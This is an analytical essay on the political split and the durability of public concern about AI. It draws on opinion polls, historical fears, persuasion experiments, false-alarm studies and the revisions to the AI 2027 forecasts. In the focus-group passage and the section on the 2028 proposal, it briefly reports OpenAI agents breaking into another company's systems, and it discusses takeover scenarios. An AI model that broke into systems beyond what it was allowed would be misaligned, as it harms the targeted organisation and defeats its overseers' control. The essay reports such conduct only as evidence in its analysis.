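| Concerned that AI will end humanity | September 2026 | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2026 | Democrats 56% | Republicans 49% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% |
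| AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |

The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap ranges from 7 to 24 points and is widest when the question is about strong worry. The two YouGov rows on extinction compare liberals with conservatives, who tend to differ more than Democrats and Republicans because both parties include moderates.

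Conservatives' concern about extinction was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, and almost all the growth in concern since then may have come from liberals and moderates. But 44% of Trump voters supported a pause in Politico's poll, compared with 58% of Harris voters.

One likely reason is that people take cues from politicians they support. President Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about human extinction. Liberals may also have come to distrust AI companies that work closely with his administration. The polls can't separate these explanations. The split also doesn't appear in every study. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

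A political party can make public concern last longer. If opposing reckless AI development became part of being a Democrat, politicians would repeat the message at every election, and supporters would hear it from friends as well as campaigners. In the model of build-up and decay, the party would supply some of the yearly effort that keeps the stock of concern from shrinking.

The same attachment could make concern less reliable. Voters who worry because their party's leaders do may stop worrying if a new leader takes a different position. A Democratic president who depended on AI for economic growth might reassure liberals, while a Republican who campaigned against AI companies might alarm conservatives. The gap took no more than three years to appear, so it could plausibly close or reverse in another three.

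Public concern about AI is also less useful if it is concentrated in one party and nobody knows when AI will arrive. The concern will have more influence if that party is in power at the time, and nobody can predict which party will govern in 2035. Campaigners preparing for a late arrival therefore have good reason to spend time on conservatives, even if liberals are easier to persuade.

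## How long public concern about a danger lasts

Some people would stay worried about AI even if campaigners stopped warning about it and no new incident made the news. Nobody can say how many, or for how long, because AI has been a major public worry only since 2023. Better evidence comes from older dangers, and from experiments in which researchers surveyed people again months after someone had tried to persuade them.

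### The issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the American public rarely keeps its attention on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem remains unsolved. Downs, an economist, described a cycle of five stages:

1. The problem exists and may already be severe, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public. People are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
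3. People gradually learn what a solution would cost. They also see that part of the problem comes from things they benefit from, as smog comes from cars.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By then another problem has usually reached the second stage.
5. The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals. But programmes that the government set up at the peak usually survive, and the problem gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

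Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it (1) harms a minority, (2) comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and (3) isn't exciting in itself. AI fits the second condition well, since many people find it useful and its developers are rich, but it fits the third badly as long as it keeps producing strange incidents.

Downs's main example was the environment. He expected concern about it to fade more slowly than concern about most problems, because pollution threatened nearly everyone and people could blame a few rich companies for it. Concern still faded. When Americans chose the most important of 15 national problems in January 1996, the environment came fourteenth, according to Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment*.

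Downs based the cycle on his impressions, not on data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For 12 areas, they could compare this activity with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. In seven of these, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after.

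Their count also supports Downs's fifth stage. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before. Housing was an exception, with about as much activity after the peak as before.

Peters and Hogwood corrected Downs in two ways. Much of the later activity replaced organisations set up in the first rush, partly because governments make mistakes when they do a lot in a short time. Attention to a war or an energy crisis also doesn't follow the cycle in the same way, because the event keeps people interested. A steady run of AI incidents could keep people interested too.

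### Fear of nuclear war

According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but by 1964 only 16% did. The share halved twice in five years, which is a half-life of two and a half years.

The danger had not shrunk along with public concern. The world's stockpile of nuclear weapons roughly doubled between 1964 and 1986. But a 1963 treaty had moved American, Soviet and British nuclear tests underground, so people heard much less about radioactive fallout, and the Vietnam War soon gave protesters a more urgent cause. Boyer thought the treaty had created an illusion of safety. A modest AI law could have the same effect if it dealt with the most visible harms but not the worst ones.

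Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened. The nuclear freeze movement wanted both countries to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and that year voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate didn't.

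Most of the public agreed with the nuclear freeze movement, but too few people cared enough to keep it going. Polls in 1983 put support for a freeze at about 72%, yet in November 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states. The movement then lost momentum, and in 1987, five years after its largest demonstration, its main organisation merged with SANE, an older peace group.

Several treaties and a peace group outlasted both waves of fear. The 1963 treaty is still in force. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and that treaty lasted until 2019. In 1991 they signed a treaty to reduce long-range weapons, though its last successor expired in February 2026. The merged peace group still exists as Peace Action. The freeze movement never got the freeze it asked for, and historians disagree about how much it contributed to the 1987 and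 1991 treaties.

Fear of AI may be harder to sustain than fear of nuclear war. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that millions of people who feared nuclear war in 1983 could remember the bombed cities of the Second World War. Nobody has a comparable memory of an AI takeover.

### Worry about climate change

Gallup has asked Americans since 1989 how much they personally worry about global warming. The share who worry "a great deal" reached 41% in 2007. *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber, 2020) describes that as a very good year for activists who had spent about 20 years on the issue. The share fell to 25% by 2011, then rose to a record 45% in 2017.

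The share of Americans who worried fell from 41% to 25% in four years. At that rate it would have halved every 5.6 years, but the fall stopped. Earlier low points, in 1997 and 2004, were also at about a quarter of the population. One explanation is that about a quarter of Americans worry whatever the news is, while others worry only in some years. If so, everyone in the second group had stopped worrying by the end of the four years, and the first group hadn't shrunk.

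In a 2012 study of what changed public concern about climate change, Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index. They compared it with the weather, scientific publications, media coverage, the economy, and the actions of politicians and campaigners. Politicians' positions and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also had an effect, but it mostly followed politics and the economy. Extreme weather had no effect on overall opinion, and efforts to inform the public about the science had very little effect.

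The study covers only 36 quarters, and a deep recession began just as Republican politicians were turning against climate laws, so it can't separate these causes cleanly. Still, its results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to maintain concern about AI by explaining the evidence. A recession could draw people's attention away from AI while the technology kept improving, unless they blamed AI for the recession.

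### Persuasion measured again later

Polls can't show how much of a change is due to a campaign. Experiments can, because researchers choose at random who gets the message.

In 2006 the campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomise about $2 million of advertising. The researchers chose when television ads started in each media market and how often they ran, while pollsters phoned about 1,000 voters a day. The heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five points in the week it ran, but almost none of that effect remained a week later. In their 2011 paper, the researchers concluded that the ads had briefly brought Perry to mind without changing what voters thought of him.

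David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found a much more durable effect in 2016. In their study of 501 voters in the Miami area, canvassers talked to some for about ten minutes about transgender people, and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. They talked to the rest about recycling. Three months later, when the researchers last surveyed the voters, the first group was still less prejudiced than the second.

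Such results are unusual. Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate was that campaign contact had no effect on whom people voted for in general elections.

The longest test of persuasive conversations comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People in Britain discussed a policy by text message with an AI model or a person. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, a median of ten months later. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

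The AI models' effect would have a half-life of about 3.6 months if it faded at a constant rate, but it probably didn't. In an earlier study led by Hackenburg, the effect faded much faster, with only about 40% left after one month. Most of the effect may fade in the first few weeks, leaving a small remainder that lasts.

It isn't clear why the effects of the Miami conversations faded less. Those conversations took place face to face and dealt with prejudice against a group, while the British ones were typed and dealt with policies. Telling stories and listening don't seem to be enough by themselves, since British conversations in which the human persuaders relied mainly on those methods changed minds no more than conversations about facts.

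### Messages about AI risk

Warnings about AI can also change minds quickly. At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, gave a short talk and then answered objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from about 51% to 57%. The average rose by 12 points among those who had heard only a little about the subject, but none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate.

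The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. But the difference between newcomers and experts fits other evidence. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also had participants read articles on AI safety, and found only a slight, inconclusive rise in concern. Campaigns may therefore have less effect as more people become familiar with the arguments.

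The content of a warning also affects which views change. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety tests. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about losing control of AI, the danger that many campaigners most want people to understand.

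People also seem to find an incident more convincing than an expert's warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the polling firm held in July and August. In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and both groups found catastrophe plausible. Engagious gives no figures for the change, and focus groups are small. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, though it had alarmed people who follow AI.

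In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about human extinction ranked lowest. The test only compared the messages with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. The result may also be out of date, because the test took place before the incidents of 2026.

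None of these experiments included a later follow-up, so nobody knows how long the effect of a warning about AI lasts. In an earlier study of 500 Americans and Dutch people, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, articles and videos raised participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction from 13.5% to 20.3%. That study didn't test how long the increase lasted either, but it cited previous research in which about half of such effects persisted. In the British conversations, at most 14% of the effect remained after ten months.

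Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants read about different kinds of AI risk and then rated their concern. Dramatic warnings did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained greater than their concern about extinction. The University of Zurich reported that Gilardi concluded public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

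However, newspapers have limited front-page space, and legislatures can pass only so many laws in a session. The experiments didn't test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms in either place.

### What can outlast attention

Laws last far longer than the attention that produced them. In *How long do policy changes matter?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 policies that narrowly passed or failed in American state referendums since 1900. Because the votes were so close, the two groups should otherwise have been similar. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. The effect of passing a policy had a half-life of about 50 years.

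The most likely reason is that people stop thinking about a policy once the vote is over. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters grew to like the policies that had passed. Fading attention therefore favours existing laws, because their opponents also lose interest.

AI laws may be less durable than other policies. Freitas-Groff found that policies were less durable if they were likely to attract more interest after the vote, and AI companies are unlikely to forget laws that cost them money. A law can also stay in force but become useless. For example, a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power might still exist in 2036, when developers could be building dangerous models with much less.

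Organisations last too, and unlike laws, they can renew attention. The US Environmental Protection Agency was founded in 1970, near the peak of the concern that Downs described, and has employed people to work on pollution ever since. In the model of build-up and decay, an organisation with a secure budget keeps supplying effort after the public has lost interest.

A generation's assumptions may last longest, though there is less evidence for this. In 1985 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked about 1,400 Americans which events of the past 50 years had been especially important. They tended to name events from their teens and early twenties. Adults under 30 have become much more wary of AI since 2022, and some of them will be running companies and government departments if advanced AI arrives in the 2040s. But people can remember the same event and draw different lessons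 from it.

### If AI arrives in one, three or ten years

The table shows how much of an effect would be left at each arrival date if it began today, nobody renewed it and it faded at a constant rate.

| What fades | Half-life | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of television ads | A week or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect of a persuasive text conversation with an AI model | 3.6 months | 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
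| Nuclear war as the most urgent problem, 1959–64 | 2.5 years | 76% | 44% | 6% |
| Great worry about global warming, 2007–11 | 5.6 years | 88% | 69% | 29% |
| Difference made by narrowly passing a state policy | 50 years | 99% | 96% | 87% |

The nuclear and climate figures probably overstate how long concern lasts after a campaign stops, because journalists and activists kept working on both subjects while concern fell. The figure for conversations after three years may be too low if a small part of their effect lasts. The figures for laws may be slightly too high for the first decades, because many policies that narrowly failed pass on a later attempt in that period. A failed forecast could also reduce concern at any time.

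If advanced AI arrives in a year, a wave of public worry like the one over nuclear war would mostly remain, but a few weeks of advertising now would have almost no effect by then. Advertising works best just before a decision, so it suits an election far better than the arrival of AI, whose date nobody knows.

One way to sustain concern is to keep repeating the message. AI safety groups have begun to sponsor social media posts and work with influencers, and an eight-week fellowship for online creators required 60% of their posts during the program to be about AI's effect on society, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Repetition can make up for a short half-life only while the funding lasts. With a half-life of 3.6 months, a campaign would have to replace about 17% of its effect every month to keep it constant.

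If AI arrives in ten years, very little of the concern that a campaign creates today is likely to remain. The campaign could still matter if it led to a law or a lasting organisation while people were paying attention. Those ten years would probably also bring new incidents and renewed public concern. Nobody can choose when these happen, but a group that already has a draft bill and experienced staff can use the opportunity whenever it comes.

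## What happens when predicted milestones slip

Public attention to a danger usually fades gradually, but trust could fall suddenly when a predicted milestone slips. People may respond less to a warning because earlier ones did not come true, which researchers call the false-alarm effect.

The best evidence on how people react to false alarms comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters issue many warnings and can check what followed.

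### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more, other things being equal.

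That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings. According to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no false-alarm effect. They surveyed 804 people within a month of severe weather in their counties and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Yet a county's false-alarm ratio didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were, which is odd if false alarms discourage action by destroying trust, since people would have to notice them first.

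Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the National Weather Service's warnings were inaccurate trusted the agency less. People who trusted it less were also less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no harm from false alarms in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether its residents took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But these surveys may have been a weak test, because they mostly compared counties with high ratios to counties with slightly higher ones. The average ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false.

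The effect is therefore plausible but far from certain, and it might be stronger for AI. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, so people may do it even if they doubt the warning. Pausing AI development could cost companies billions of dollars, so a small loss of trust might be enough to prevent a pause.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they then miss more real dangers. Between 2011 and 2015 the National Weather Service cut its false-alarm ratio from 73% to 70%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Over the same period, the share of tornadoes it detected in advance fell from 75% to 58%.

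### Stating the odds

When the evidence is uncertain, forecasters can also warn people and say how uncertain it is. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment testing whether this helps, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiment in detail.

Psychology students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights, 18 of which were freezing. Salting the roads cost $1,000, while failing to salt them before a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how high the chance had to be before the computer recommended salt.

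| Lowest chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 |

Students who got the most false alarms made the worst decisions. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which slightly reduced false alarms, had no significant effect on students' trust, their decisions or how closely they followed the advice.

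Telling students the probability of freezing worked better. Among students whose computer used the 20% threshold, those who also saw the probability followed the advice more closely and made better decisions. Their trust averaged 2.8 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.4 for those who didn't see it. That difference could be due to chance, but across all four thresholds the students who saw probabilities were significantly more trusting. One likely reason is that a forecast of a 30% chance of freezing doesn't look wrong when the night stays mild.

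Two results from LeClerc's earlier experiments are less encouraging. Students who started with inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. And when the chance of freezing was around 20%, just high enough to justify salting, students who saw this probability chose to salt less often than students who saw only a temperature. A campaigner who gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe could have the same problem, because 20% may sound too low to worry about.

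Changing a forecast before the event seems to damage trust less than getting it wrong. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023), 398 students decided whether to close schools because of snow after seeing one forecast two days ahead and another the day before. Wrong forecasts reduced their trust, while revised forecasts increased it, perhaps because a revision alerted them to the uncertainty. In earlier experiments from the same laboratory, revisions had reduced trust, but by less than errors did.

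Burgeno and Joslyn distinguish trust in a forecaster's track record from trust in the forecaster's intentions. They tested only the first, and the students in their study had no reason to suspect the forecasters' motives. People who warn about AI need both kinds of trust, since their opponents often accuse them of exaggerating for money or influence.

### After a failed prophecy

A failed prediction also affects the people who made it. In December 1954 a small group near Chicago waited for a great flood that its leader, Dorothy Martin, had predicted for the 21st. Members expected flying saucers to rescue them. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had sent observers to join the group, and later described what happened in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

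According to *When Prophecy Fails*, most members who waited together kept their faith when no flood came, and began to seek publicity and converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have seen. Members who had given up jobs or possessions would have found it painful to admit their mistake, and winning converts would have reassured them that they were right.

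If people who warn about AI behaved like this, a missed date would make them more insistent, and outsiders would have good reason to stop listening. But the original story may be largely false. In a 2025 study of Festinger's recently unsealed papers, Thomas Kelly found that the group had sought converts well before the predicted flood, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The observers had also interfered. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority, and others had invented psychic messages.

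Kelly concluded that the researchers knew their book's central claims were false. Even if that accusation is wrong, researchers who help steer a group can't show how its members would have behaved without them.

Other groups have reacted differently. In a study published in 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described more than 100 members of a church who spent 42 days in underground shelters, waiting for a nuclear war. They came out with their faith intact but made little effort to convert anyone. A failed prophecy evidently doesn't have one predictable effect on believers. AI forecasters are better judged by whether they change their forecasts when the evidence changes.

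### AI 2027 and its changing dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario that describes, often month by month, how AI might take over coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent (far more capable than any human) by the end of that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group that wrote it wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, since every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly.

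AI 2027's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing, but by publication his median had moved to 2028, and Eli Lifland's was later still. Kokotajlo therefore already thought, when the scenario was published, that AI would more likely than not reach its milestones after 2027.

In late 2025 Kokotajlo's forecast was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, suggested on X that the "AI 2027" project change its name. Kokotajlo replied that the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario and had since moved a bit later. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity.

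The group responded that month in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They wrote that they had never been confident that AI would arrive in 2027 and that their views had shifted gradually. The website for their forecasting model had also shown Lifland's settings by default, so readers could mistake a difference between two forecasters for a change of mind. They switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

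*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) scored the first year of the AI 2027 scenario. Most of the events it described were on schedule, but its numerical measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, AI was predicted to score 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, had reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

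A pace of 65% implies a fairly modest delay. In the scenario, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this takes about 32 months, and the transition to superintelligence lasts from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, more data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%.

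In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought forward the group's median dates for an "Automated Coder" because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at software engineering that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates again in August.

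| Update | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | About 65% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 65% |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 70–90% |

In November the whole group came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. The calculation rests on a rough estimate, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

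A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so Lifland's expected date had moved by at least about two years in three months. The group also tried to work out why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Anyone who dismissed its warnings in January because the dates had moved later should, by the same reasoning, have become much more worried in November.

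Croxton (2026) soon reported the change in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article for the news site Defense One, writing that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel now expected it by 2030, and also included a section on the many people who remained sceptical.

### Whether the warnings were false alarms

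People often argue that the panic about AI will come to nothing because earlier panics did. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, examined a version of this argument that compared AI with old fears about coffee, and found it hard to see how the argument was supposed to work. A few failed alarms show that people sometimes misjudge danger, but so do disasters that nobody expected.

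A better approach is to score the predictions people actually made about AI. Some gave dates that were too early. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, which is close to the predicted share but well after the predicted date. More generally, Todd found that what AI company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

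Most other forecasters predicted dates that were too late. The table shows some of the predictions Todd examined. FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics problems. A time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 (median) | AI solved one in September 2026 |
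| Todd, August 2025: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: a three-hour time horizon, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | AI reached it in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company has an annual revenue rate of $38 billion in September 2026 | Anthropic's was about $65 billion |

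Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, even though it predicted faster overall progress than occurred. Todd isn't a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But the exercise also counts against Todd's own forecasts, which gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

Most of these errors were underestimates, closer to a tornado forecaster's missed storms than to false alarms. But they concern AI's capabilities and revenue, while most warnings are about harm. Even if AI keeps beating forecasts on mathematics tests, a warning of catastrophe by a certain date will be wrong if none has happened by then. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

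### The proposal for 2028

Two months after *AI 2027* appeared, Valentine, a writer on the forum LessWrong, suggested in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people worried about AI should pause and rethink their focus on doom if 2028 arrived and the situation felt much as it did in 2025. Valentine supported the campaigns under way at the time and was not asking anyone to stop sooner.

Valentine thought that warnings about AI always seemed to be getting more urgent, while AGI always seemed imminent. For about 20 years, advocates had mainly tried to frighten people into donating, joining the research or frightening others. Fear makes sense in a burning house, but Valentine compared AI risk to a house sinking into quicksand over decades, where frightened people wear themselves out without escaping. People who are always afraid may also start to excuse deceit that serves the cause. Valentine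 wanted advocates to describe a future they hoped for as well as one they feared.

More speculatively, Valentine suggests that some of the fear comes from early emotional pain that people project onto the world. Valentine admits that this would be hard to disprove even if it were false, and that the danger from AI could be real either way.

Valentine also foresaw that if *AI 2027* failed to come true, its supporters could excuse the failure by saying that the warning itself had changed events. Valentine therefore wanted people to agree in advance on what they would expect to see in each case.

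Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was the wrong deadline because it made no sense under roughly 80% of registered predictions. Most people Habryka knew who expected AI fairly soon thought it most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. Habryka preferred to look for a change in the causes of progress, which might slow markedly if companies could no longer scale up AI just by spending more and had to expand the world's chip production first.

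A simple calculation shows how much a quiet 2027 should change someone's mind. Suppose a person is undecided between two theories of AI progress. The fast theory gives a 50% chance that AI arrives by the end of 2027, and the slow theory gives 5%. If AI doesn't arrive, the probability of the fast theory falls from 50% to 34%, because

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.34

If the fast theory had given only a 20% chance, its probability would barely change, falling to 46%. Habryka was therefore right that a quiet 2027 would be little evidence about forecasts centred on the 2030s.

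As of the end of 2026, Valentine's condition seems unlikely to be met, since AI has already solved a famous mathematics problem and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. But 2028 has also become a fairer test of the AI Futures Project than it was when Habryka replied. The group now gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. If 2027 passes without a slowdown or any such AI, the group's theory of progress should lose a good deal of support.

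### Fatigue, ridicule and relaxed standards

A delayed milestone could exhaust the people who give warnings, encourage opponents to mock them, or lead AI companies to relax their standards. The evidence is much stronger for some of these reactions than for others.

The only evidence of fatigue is personal testimony. Valentine describes burnout among people who worry about AI, including Valentine's own, but this doesn't show how common it is or whether missed dates cause it. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI, so the cause still had supporters six months after the mockery. But people who had given up would not have signed, and nobody has counted them.

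Ridicule is the best documented of these reactions, because Krishnan and others mocked the scenario in public. It is much harder to show that the mockery changed anyone's mind. Polls from the period measured concern about AI but did not track trust in AI forecasters. Between 2025 and 2026, Americans' concern barely moved in Pew's surveys, while their opinion of AI worsened in Gallup's. AI could hardly have become less salient to the public, because almost nobody named it as the country's most important problem.

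Concern might have risen more if the predicted milestones had not slipped, but most respondents had probably never heard of the revised dates. Ridicule may do more damage among the few officials and journalists who follow AI closely, or if organised opponents of regulation use it in their campaigns.

There is no good evidence that the slip led companies to relax their standards. In February 2026, a few weeks after the headlines about later dates, Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause. But that decision was about what competitors were doing, and people at AI companies don't seem to have concluded that powerful AI was far away. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that some company researchers they respected still expected AI to automate AI research soon, and sooner than the group itself did. These researchers were repeating their predictions in public and in private.

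Companies may be more affected by false alarms about their own models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, partly because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Many researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

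After several such episodes, staff might expect every model they fear to turn out harmless, just as NASA's managers grew used to damaged O-rings. OpenAI's later behaviour doesn't suggest that one false alarm had this effect, since the company still published a long report on GPT-4's risks in 2023 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. The danger is probably greater for a company that withholds several models in a row, loses customers each time and then sees competitors release similar models without trouble.

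The slip of early 2026 tested all these reactions only mildly, because the dates moved later by a year or two and then moved earlier again within months. A forecast that stayed wrong for ten years could do far more damage, especially if governments had passed expensive laws because of it.

### Warnings that can survive a slip

People who warn about AI can limit the damage from a missed forecast by giving a range of dates. In August 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project each gave three dates, by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an Automated Coder.

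| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If no Automated Coder exists by the summer of 2030, Kokotajlo will have been badly wrong, while Lifland will have little to explain. A wide range is safer for the forecaster's reputation but gives less guidance to someone deciding what to do next year. Readers may also miss the range if the title contains a single year, as the group learned from *AI 2027*.

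Forecasts can also state their conditions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its forecasts would not be proved wrong if governments slowed development down. Without such a condition, a warning that leads people to prevent harm can look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and when few systems failed on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. But a vague condition can excuse any missed forecast, so forecasters should say beforehand what would count as a slowdown, such as a law that limits the size of training runs.

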